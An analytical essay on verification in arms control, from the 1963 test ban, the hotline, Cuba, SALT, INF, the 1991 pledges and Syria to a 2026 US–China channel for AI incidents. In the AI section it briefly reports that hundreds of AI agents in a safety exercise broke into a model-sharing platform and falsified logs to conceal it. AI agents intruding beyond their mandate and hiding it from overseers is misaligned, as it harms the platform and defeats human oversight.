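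When Kennedy sent the limited treaty to the Senate in August, he assured senators that it would not "halt American nuclear progress" or reduce the need for military strength. According to a floor speech in CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), all but one of the witnesses before the committee believed the United States had nuclear superiority. Senators who wanted this much reassurance about a treaty without inspectors would presumably have been harder on one that depended on them. The Senate never voted on a comprehensive ban in those years, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted one with seven inspections, or with three.

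### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom limit their weapons, even though doing so would save both sides money. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can remove that fear by allowing inspection. Inspection must therefore have some drawback.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it:

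1. If the first state succeeds in arming, it can demand more. The monitoring state therefore has a reason to act beforehand, by arming too or by attacking.
2. A deal saves both of them these costs. The monitoring state offers a reward for not arming and withdraws it if it detects cheating.
3. The reward works only if detection is likely enough. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
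4. If the monitoring state's own intelligence is good enough, the two can make a "closed deal" without any access.
5. If it is not, the monitored state has to open up. Access may also reveal bases, weaknesses or other secrets. If it reveals too much, the monitoring state does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The need to stay below that point is the security requirement.
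6. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the monitored state.

If access revealed only whether the monitored state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because that state could keep granting more access without harming itself.

Cheating does not pay when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

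The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose and the right side is the temptation. The symbols mean:

- δ: how much the next period counts compared with this one
- λ: the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds
- τ: the chance of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- S: what the two states together save by keeping the deal
- W: what the cheat could expect once armed
- V: what it would be left with if caught
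- k: the cost of one period of secret arming

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, chosen so that the results are three and seven. Two states, one monitoring the other, divide benefits worth 10 in each period. Each period counts for 0.9 of the one before it, so the total is 100. The second state can try to arm secretly, which costs 1 per period and has a 10% chance of success. In a conflict while the second state is unarmed, the monitoring state could expect 55 and the second state 40, so conflict destroys 5. Once armed, the second state could expect 70 from a conflict.

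If the monitoring state's own instruments have a 20% chance of catching an attempt, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) × 5 = 1.26, and the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × (70 − 40) − 1 = 1.70. The temptation exceeds the expected loss, so cheating is worthwhile and there is no closed deal.

Each inspection added to the model raises the chance of detection by four percentage points, but it also shifts one unit of advantage in a conflict from the inspected state to the inspecting state. Under the model's security condition, the inspecting state must not be able to get more than about 58.1 by attacking the other. Above that, the deal is not worth enough to keep the inspecting state from attacking and also keep the inspected state from shutting the inspectors out and arming.

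| Inspections a year | Chance of detection | Expected loss from cheating | Temptation | Cheating deterred? | Inspecting state's gain from conflict | Safe for inspected state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.26 | 1.70 | No | 55 | Yes |
| 3 | 32% | 1.75 | 1.97 | No | 58 | Yes |
| 4 | 36% | 1.91 | 2.06 | No | 59 | No |
| 7 | 48% | 2.39 | 2.33 | Yes | 62 | No |

(The temptation grows with inspections because the model measures it against what the cheat would be left with if caught, and an exposed state would be left with less.)

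The inspecting state needs at least seven visits and the inspected state can accept at most three, so they cannot agree. If each visit shifted only 0.4 units of advantage instead of 1, any number from four to seven would be acceptable to both. If the inspecting state's own instruments could detect 31% of attempts to cheat instead of 20%, the two states would not need inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman's model fits the test ban imperfectly because its basic version assumes that monitoring can miss a violation but never gives a false alarm, whereas false alarms from earthquakes were the main difficulty in 1963. They expect that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but they accept that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain.

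### Why some activities are worse than others

Coe and Vaynman use the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s to show that the need for inspectors depends on the weapon being limited. The great powers limited large warships without inspectors because these ships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see them. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because a factory could switch from civil to military planes and inspections would have shown Britain's rivals how weak its defences were.

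Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that governments have limited plenty of it anyway, including rockets, aircraft and ships. They argue that what matters is how the overlap affects the information each side can get. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control for AI, draws two properties from their work. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish the military use from the civilian one, and the second is how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian industry.

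Inspectors must get closer when military equipment is hard to tell from civilian equipment, and they see more unrelated activity when the two share a site. A missile silo is easy to distinguish and stands apart from ordinary business. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to look closely, and the building around it may be full of a company's trade secrets.

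Underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, but not from civilian activity, and they had little connection to civilian industry. Moscow still had much to lose from inspection because it treated so much of its territory as secret. The risk was that inspectors would see what else was near the sites, including military secrets, which is how Coe and Vaynman frame the problem.

### Gallagher's account

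Another explanation starts with politics in Washington. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a book on test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, Nancy Gallagher argues that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements. As Daley summarises her argument, instruments cannot settle what counts as adequate verification. Their detection limits and the cost of evasion narrow the range of reasonable views, but politicians decide how much risk to accept within that range.

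This lets opponents of a treaty treat any remaining doubt as disqualifying. Decoupling, which means muffling a test by setting it off in a cavity, raised such a doubt. Fisk's panel had assumed the highest estimate of how much a cavity could muffle a test, which gave anyone who wanted to stop the treaty a respectable number to quote. The panel was not necessarily acting in bad faith, since a cautious adviser may well start from the worst case.

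*The politics of verification* (1993), an article with almost the same title as Gallagher's book, is blunter about other talks on limiting nuclear tests. It accuses opponents of a ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then calling them a fatal flaw. It argues that adequate verification was feasible, so the main obstacle was the attitude of several US administrations.

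Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter, but that this alone would not prevent a treaty. If inspection revealed no secrets, the two governments could adopt the level of monitoring that the most suspicious hawk demanded. In their view, hawks can block a treaty only because the other side will not accept that level. This is a good answer if hawks have a fixed standard, but it fails if they raise the standard each time someone meets it, and Gallagher's account gives reasons to expect that some will.

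### Three against seven

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the dispute of early 1963 looks like the example above. Washington needed at least seven on-site inspections to deter cheating, but Moscow could safely allow three at most, so no number satisfied both.

It is hard to see why a fourth visit each year would have been much more dangerous than the third. If inspectors were spies, three visits would already have let them in. Seven would have let them see more, but no Soviet document that Coe and Vaynman cite calculates how many visits would have been too dangerous. Both figures were also bargaining positions, so neither necessarily showed the limit of what that side would accept.

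The American number is no easier to derive from seismology. If one of the estimated 75 unidentified Soviet tremors a year was a secret test and inspectors picked sites at random, three visits would give a 4% chance of going to the right place, and seven would give 9%. With five secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 19% with three visits and 40% with seven. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they would also have had to find proof once they arrived.

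Seven visits were therefore roughly twice as good as three. Whether either number was enough depended on how much a Soviet leader would have feared being caught, and seismologists had no special knowledge of that. Daley is probably right that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. This supports Gallagher's view.

The two governments disputed more than the number of inspections. Daley mentions inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) adds the reliability of automatic seismic stations. A visit could have meant a few hours at one spot under escort or weeks of travel through a region. Three of the longer visits might have revealed more than seven of the shorter ones, so the two governments could not have settled the matter by compromising on five.

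*Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes, 2021) links the Soviet refusal of seven test ban inspections to the failure of efforts to verify limits on chemical and biological weapons, which no remote instrument could check.

By mid-June 1963 Khrushchev was again refusing any inspections, so the gap was wider than when Moscow had offered three and Washington had wanted seven. Gallagher's account explains well why Washington did not accept three when it could have. It explains less about why Moscow treated even a few visits as a large concession and then withdrew the offer. The fear of exposing military secrets better explains that.

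## Communication links, which need no monitoring

On 20 June 1963, twelve days before Khrushchev accepted a test ban without inspections, American and Soviet representatives in Geneva signed a memorandum on the Direct Communications Link, known as the hotline. The memorandum took effect the same day. It required neither inspectors nor national technical means, because each government could check the other's compliance by sending a message.

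### How the hotline worked

EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* attributes the link to the communication difficulties of October 1962. Khrushchev reportedly sent Kennedy one message over Radio Moscow because that was faster than going through his own foreign ministry. This detail comes from Today in History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers*, an unsigned web page, so it needs some caution. But a leader who has to negotiate by radio broadcast can't say anything in private, which is reason enough to want a direct line.

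The *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (FAS, 1963) mainly required each government to keep its own end of the link working continuously and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. An annex covered the equipment in great detail.

The link carried typed text between teletype machines, although it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. According to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the main telegraph circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' service messages and served as a back-up, according to an extract on the website of Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace academy.

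Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each needed the other's machines. Each side gave the other four sets of these machines free, with tools, manuals and a year's supply of spare parts. The United States also sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding equipment for the Moscow end. Each government prepared the key tapes the other needed to decode its messages, and the embassies delivered them.

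Operators tested the line every hour, according to Today in History. The Americans typically sent passages from Shakespeare, an encyclopedia or news reports, and the Soviets sent pages from a Russian dictionary or articles from *Pravda*. If a test message failed to arrive, the side expecting it knew within the hour that something was wrong.

The tests let Washington confirm that its messages reached the terminal in Moscow, but not that anyone took them to Khrushchev, as the memorandum required. A working line also did not guarantee that the messages were true. These gaps mattered less than they would have under a test ban, because a government that let its end of the line fail would also have cut itself off, without gaining any military advantage. A leader who did not want to talk could leave a message unanswered.

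The link also revealed very little. Each government made the arrangements on its own territory, so neither had to let foreign inspectors near anything secret. The trade-off between transparency and security, which made inspections so hard to agree on, hardly arose.

The two governments kept improving the link. In 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, according to FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps and charts and were much faster than teletype, according to a State Department page, *Agreement Between The United States of America*.

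### Channels, duties to notify and restrictions

The hotline was easy to check because of what the governments had promised. Promises between rivals differ a good deal in this respect:

- A channel is a promise to keep a means of communication open. The other side finds out whether it works by using it.
- A duty to notify is a promise to report certain events. If no report comes, there may have been no event, or the other side may have hidden one.
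- A restriction is a promise that something will not happen. To check it, a government needs some way of noticing the forbidden thing, and silence tells it nothing.

The Accidents Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971, is a good test of this distinction because it contains several kinds of promise. It was meant to stop an accident or false alarm from starting a nuclear war. It provides for no inspections and has no verification article.

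| Promise in the 1971 agreement | Kind | Could the other side notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the hotline for urgent information | Channel | Yes, if messages failed to come or came another way |
| Announce missile launches that will go beyond national territory towards the other party | Duty to notify | Yes, because its warning systems would probably see the missile |
| Report an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war | Duty to notify | Probably only if the weapon exploded or someone leaked the news |
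| Report unidentified objects on missile warning systems, if they could risk war | Duty to notify | Hardly ever |
| Maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons | None of the three | No |

Some duties to notify, such as the promise to announce missile launches, are easy to check because the other side can see the event for itself. An unannounced launch is evidence of a breach. National technical means therefore help to check notification too, even though they do not appear in the agreement.

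The promise about safeguards does not fit the distinction, because it required a government to do something rather than to report or refrain. In practice it resembled a restriction on a hidden activity, because the safeguards were inside military bases and command systems, where the other side could not check them.

A government had good reason to keep some of these promises even when nobody could check. If one of its weapons exploded by accident near the other side's forces, it would want to explain before that side retaliated. It had much less reason to report an embarrassing accident that harmed nobody abroad.

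### The AI channel of September 2026

The United States and China have since agreed to set up a link for AI incidents. In September 2026, before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

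Both governments announced the results of the state visit on 25 and 26 September in nearly the same words. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry announced a channel for "AI incidents", with the next exchange in November. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

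These announcements promise a channel, but it is less clear whether they also create a duty to notify. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. In November Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That would allow warnings but not necessarily require them.

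Outside experts have suggested different meanings for "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in written comments for the Straits Times article whether it meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, the US broadcaster, that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that deliberately attacked the other would be unlikely to report it.

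Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments could then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The superpowers of 1971 needed that first step less because they owned the weapons they had promised to report on. With AI, silence from Washington might mean that no incident had occurred, that the government was hiding one, or that a company had not reported one.

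The company might not know either. VOA describes an incident in which nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI models and were taking part in a safety exercise. They falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

Some AI incidents would be visible to the other side, as missile launches were in 1971. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would see the damage without being notified, though it would still have to trace the cause. If a model misbehaved only inside an American laboratory, Beijing would probably see nothing. A duty to notify would add the most in cases like this, where a breach of that duty would be hardest to catch.

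EconoTimes notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The 1963 memorandum required each government to name an agency responsible for maintaining the line and transmitting messages promptly. An earlier attempt at US–China talks on AI suggests why staffing matters. In Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as a mismatch. The channel did not survive the change of US administration, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how it was staffed.

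The two governments will know whether the AI channel works once they try it. Everyone else has to rely on the governments' announcements. As late as 11 November, Bessent was describing a direct alert channel as something the coming talks would create, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Shenzhen and the November round

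Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

This is a vague restriction, and a later VOA report points out that no written statement released after the talks contains it. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account included no limits on military systems. The presidents may have agreed on exactly what Bessent described, or on a general principle that he then made more specific.

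Even Bessent's version leaves its scope open, because "any military decisions" covers far more than "major military actions". Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

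Monitoring would be difficult in any case, because a satellite image of a strike's result will not show whether a person or a program authorised it. An officer could also approve every machine recommendation within seconds and still satisfy the literal terms. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions humans must make.

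The understanding goes further than one that Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its broader scope doesn't make it easier to check, and it has even less official text than the nuclear understanding, which the White House published.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the separate AI dialogue was due to hold its next round on 27 November. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 24 November, the Chinese opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the round as due that month. No public report that it took place seems to have appeared by 4 December, so it is unclear whether the governments met quietly, postponed the meeting or dropped it.

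The US and Chinese armed forces held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements within the US administration had slowed it.

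### Whether a channel is worth having without arms control

Lonergan argues that the September measures are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. She defines confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Such steps can lower the risk that an accident or misunderstanding leads to escalation.

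That seems right about the channel and the dialogue. The 1963 hotline served the same purpose, although its memorandum gave both governments definite duties. The Shenzhen understanding is harder to classify. It would restrain military use of AI if the governments treated it as binding, but nothing published suggests that they do.

The case for the channel starts from how easily one side could misread an AI incident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times article, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in the United States or China. He writes that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, similarly argues that rivals who already distrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for intentional escalation.

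There is also little sign that the channel is displacing a stronger agreement. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. If they are right, the realistic alternative to a channel is no agreement, so even a line that one side used only occasionally would be an improvement.

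However, a government that had attacked deliberately would also send a message saying "this was an accident." To be believed, a government whose attack really was an accident might have to share logs or explain how its model got out of control, and those details could expose company secrets or security flaws. Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. The line itself needs no monitoring, but a government that receives a warning through it may still want a way to verify the warning.

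## Whether speed explains the narrow scope

The hotline needed no monitoring, so it cannot show whether haste keeps inspection out of an agreement. Agreements that restricted or removed weapons are a better test. If governments left inspection out of fast agreements because they had no time to negotiate it, they should have included it more often when they had years to talk.

| Agreement | Trigger | Time to conclude | Scope | Means of checking |
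|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, October 1962 | Discovery of the missiles | Three days of letters | Missiles, and later bombers | Air photographs; counts on ships' decks |
| Limited test ban, August 1963 | Missile crisis; fallout | Under ten months from the crisis, eight years from the first talks | All nuclear tests except underground | National technical means |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, May 1972 | No single crisis | Two and a half years | Missile launchers; missile defences | National technical means |
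| INF Treaty, December 1987 | New Soviet and American missiles in Europe | Six years, including a break of 16 months | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection, declarations, national technical means |
| US and Soviet pledges, September–October 1991 | Failed coup in Moscow | Under seven weeks from the coup | Most tactical nuclear weapons | None agreed |
| US–Russian framework on Syria, September 2013 | Chemical attack on Ghouta | 24 days | All Syrian chemical weapons | On-site inspection |

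In this group, the speed of negotiation is a poor guide to whether an agreement includes inspectors. Two of the four fast agreements relied on evidence gathered from outside the country being monitored, one required inspection, and one had no agreed verification. The slow agreements split evenly between those with inspection and those without, if SALT I and the ABM Treaty count as one.

### Cuba: inspection promised, then refused

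Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the missile crisis by letter between 26 and 28 October 1962, and they agreed on inspection almost at once. On 27 October Khrushchev proposed that, if Cuba gave permission, people trusted by the UN Security Council check on the spot that the missiles had gone. Kennedy asked for the missiles to be removed under UN observation. The next day Khrushchev wrote that he was prepared to let UN representatives verify the dismantling. The State Department's Office of the Historian reprints the main passages of the letters.

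The Cuban missile crisis is some evidence against the claim that governments in a hurry cannot agree on inspection. At the height of the crisis, Khrushchev took two days to accept inspection, which Soviet negotiators had resisted for years in the test ban talks. But he was offering access to Cuba, where inspectors would see much less of the Soviet Union's own defences.

Fidel Castro had not agreed to any terms. According to the Wilson Center, an American research institute, he rejected inspectors in a statement on 28 October, and the question caused friction between Havana and Moscow for years. U Thant, the acting UN Secretary-General, travelled to Havana and returned with assurances that the missiles would leave but no inspection rights, according to the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*.

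The United States fell back on aerial surveillance and other means of observation, which Kennedy announced on 2 November would continue until an equally satisfactory international arrangement replaced them. By then photographs showed that Soviet crews had dismantled or were dismantling every known medium-range missile site. The crews had also removed the missiles, and US officials did not know where they had taken them.

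The Soviet negotiator Vasily Kuznetsov proposed that Moscow list the ships carrying the missiles and let American ships come alongside to count the missiles. Washington accepted on 7 November, by which time six of the nine ships had already sailed.

To count the missiles, an aircraft or warship found each Soviet freighter, hailed it, and asked the crew to pull back the canvas on deck. American sailors then photographed a long cylinder inside a weather seal. Gilpatric told the Navy not to ask crews to break the seals. One ship, the *Volgoles*, refused to uncover anything on 8 November but complied the next morning. By 11 November the Navy had counted 42 missiles, the number Kuznetsov had declared.

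The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* describes both the photographs of Cuba and the counts at sea as national technical means. The term fits the photographs, but the counts were a cooperative measure because they depended on Soviet ship lists and on captains willing to lift the canvas.

The Navy confirmed that the declared missiles had left, but it could not confirm that Moscow had declared them all. On 30 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff had estimated that there were 48 medium-range missiles alone. The Navy also flew a neutron detector over the *Bratsk*, one of the freighters, got an inconclusive reading, tried again and found nothing. The negative reading did little to show whether the cylinders were real missiles, because Soviet documents suggest that the warheads had left on another ship.

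In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1962) announced on 20 November that he was lifting the quarantine, the naval blockade of arms shipments to Cuba. Khrushchev had just agreed to withdraw his IL-28 bombers as well, and to let the Americans count them as they left. Asked whether adequate verification meant on-site inspection, Kennedy replied that it should, but that Castro's refusal had forced the United States to use its own resources. He also passed on a Soviet assurance that all nuclear weapons had left Cuba.

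That assurance was false. Soviet military documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that 98 tactical warheads, meant for short-range weapons, were still on the island. They left on 1 December aboard the *Arkhangelsk*. American intelligence did not know what the ship was carrying, and the secret lasted until 1992. Analysts had photographed the storage bunkers but decided that they could not hold nuclear weapons without guard posts or extra fencing, according to another National Security Archive publication.

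Inspectors might not have done better. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet envoy in Havana, told Castro that even inspections had practically no chance of finding the warheads. He was trying to placate Castro, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But a warhead is much easier to hide than a missile, and inspectors would have gone to the missile sites first.

Strictly speaking, the warheads did not breach the bargain, because both sides understood it to cover only weapons that could reach the United States. Mikoyan had them sent home because he had come to doubt that Moscow could control Castro, not because of concerns about verification.

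Kennedy had made his promise not to invade Cuba conditional on adequate verification, and because the inspection never happened, he never made the promise formal. A later memorandum to the president, also in the Office of the Historian collection, describes the understanding as "never formally buttoned down". Khrushchev had complained in December 1962 that the American side of the bargain was harder to demonstrate than his own. He could show missiles leaving, whereas a promise not to invade has to hold for years.

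Haste did hinder inspection at one point. Both governments were willing to have the Red Cross inspect cargoes bound for Cuba, with four Swedish ships carrying the teams, but an argument over who would pay to charter the ships nearly ended the plan. A standing inspectorate would already have had transport and a budget.

### SALT I: why the negotiators counted launchers

The SALT negotiators had two and a half years and still did not provide for inspectors. American reconnaissance satellites did the monitoring, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*.

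The Interim Agreement held the United States to 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It also capped submarine launch tubes but did not limit bombers or the number of warheads.

Satellites were well suited to counting silos. A silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes many months to build and stays where it is, so pictures taken a few weeks apart will show a new one under construction. Satellites could not reliably count missiles, which can be stored in warehouses, or warheads, which sit under the missile's nose cone.

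Counting launchers also closed a loophole. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises the US Congress, if a new treaty cut missiles but left their launchers standing, a country could secretly put extra missiles into the empty silos unless there was inspection or some new means of verification. A missile is much less immediately useful without a launcher, so limiting launchers indirectly restricts missiles.

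The narrow scope had attractions besides verifiability. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month of the signing, note that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers. The Soviet Union was building them, so a freeze stopped Soviet construction and required little of the Americans. The United States was ahead in warheads and was about to put several on each missile, which gave it less reason to want warheads counted.

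The notes also include a complaint that Moscow wanted limits on production and deployment but would not accept the inspection needed to check them. More time did not change this. The SALT II treaty took until 1979 and also relied on national technical means, helped by rules that made weapons easier to count.

Later treaties kept to launchers and missiles for similar reasons. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the 2010 New START treaty on long-range weapons, explains in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that satellites can see these objects and that the other side can count them during destruction. She adds that neither Washington nor Moscow has been willing to let foreign inspectors into its sensitive warhead facilities.

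### The INF Treaty: what changed in the 1980s

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Many of these travelled on trucks, so satellites could not count them as they counted silos. The treaty gave each side several kinds of access:

- Inspectors checked the other side's opening declarations of missiles and sites.
- They watched the destruction of the missiles.
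- They could visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for three years, then 15 times a year for five years and 10 times a year for another five.
- Up to 30 of them could live beside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and check what came out of the gate.

Votkinsk needed this monitoring because it assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on whether to allow three or seven inspections a year.

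Gottemoeller attributes the breakthrough to American insistence and eventual Soviet agreement. The insistence was not new. According to a paper published by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, Washington demanded some form of on-site inspection in all its arms talks with Moscow from 1946 to 1970. That is too sweeping, because Washington offered partial test bans without inspection. Soviet policy, however, changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. In September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises on its territory, more than a year before it signed the INF Treaty.

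Designing inspections took less than half of the six years of INF talks. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 and returned in March 1985. The United States presented a draft treaty in March 1987, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the final text that December. Once Moscow had accepted the principle of inspections, the two sides wrote one of the most detailed inspection regimes of the Cold War in nine months. That would fit within the one-year limit for a fast agreement, although specialists in both governments had studied the problem for much longer.

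Inspectors could visit only sites on an agreed list. The United States had earlier demanded the right to inspect suspect sites elsewhere, but it dropped the demand once the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it, partly because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Gottemoeller argues that their absence left the treaty vulnerable, and after 2010 the United States learned that Russia was developing a banned missile. But American intelligence found the missile without inspectors, and inspectors limited to listed sites might never have seen it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

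### The 1991 pledges: fast, broad and unchecked

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and American officials worried about who would control its nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

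Neither government could count these weapons from outside, because a few soldiers can carry a nuclear artillery shell and the gun that fires it also fires ordinary shells. The pledges covered the weapons anyway, without inspections or an exchange of figures. The pledges are therefore a counterexample to the claim that fast agreements cover only what each side can check for itself.

The pledges should count as an agreement, and therefore as evidence against the claim, even though nobody signed anything. Bush invited Moscow to match his steps and Moscow did, so each side got the restraint it wanted from the other.

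The pledges were possible mainly because the weapons had become much less useful. NATO had kept nuclear artillery in Germany to stop a Soviet invasion, but Germany had reunited in 1990 and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, had dissolved in July 1991. Bush's forces could do without the weapons he was giving up, even if Gorbachev had not reciprocated. Gorbachev had his own reason to move warheads to fewer, safer places. Because each leader acted on his own authority, neither needed a treaty text or a Senate vote.

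In Coe and Vaynman's model, the chance of detection matters when a weapon is valuable enough to be worth cheating for. If hiding a stock of artillery shells would give a state almost no advantage, the burden of hiding them outweighs the benefit, and the state has no reason to cheat even if it could never be caught.

By May 1992, Soviet tactical weapons had been moved from the other republics to Russia, which was what Washington most wanted. But the lack of verification caused problems later. Western estimates of the original Soviet stock ranged from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000, so when Russia reported large reductions, outsiders could not tell how many weapons remained. American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all of its pledges, and without agreed figures or inspectors, the two governments had no good way to settle the dispute.

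### Syria: inspection within weeks

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, and killed hundreds of people. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes on the Syrian government. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and on 14 September the American and Russian foreign ministers, John Kerry and Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a framework in Geneva.

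Its demands went further than those of the INF Treaty. Syria had to list its chemical weapons and facilities within a week and give inspectors an immediate and unrestricted right to visit any site in the country. Inspectors were to finish their first inspections of declared sites by November, and all chemical weapons material and equipment was to be gone by mid-2014.

Washington and Moscow could agree quickly on inspections in Syria because neither had to admit inspectors to its own territory. Syria bore the risk of exposing military secrets, but refusing would probably have led to American air strikes, and Moscow, its main arms supplier, was pressing it to accept. President Bashar al-Assad could therefore accept more exposure than a state that was free to refuse.

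The two governments could also use an existing inspection system rather than invent one in 24 days. Diplomats had spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries it out, already had trained inspectors and written procedures. Syria joined the convention, and the framework sped up the usual timetable and widened the inspectors' access.

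In 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had likewise agreed on inspections in Cuba, which depended on the Soviets, but Castro refused the kind of inspections that Assad later accepted. Cuba faced a real threat, but Khrushchev had made his promise without Castro's consent and then needed to repair the alliance. The United States could also accept Castro's refusal because it could see large missiles on launch sites and ships' decks. It had no comparable way to count containers of sarin ingredients in Syria.

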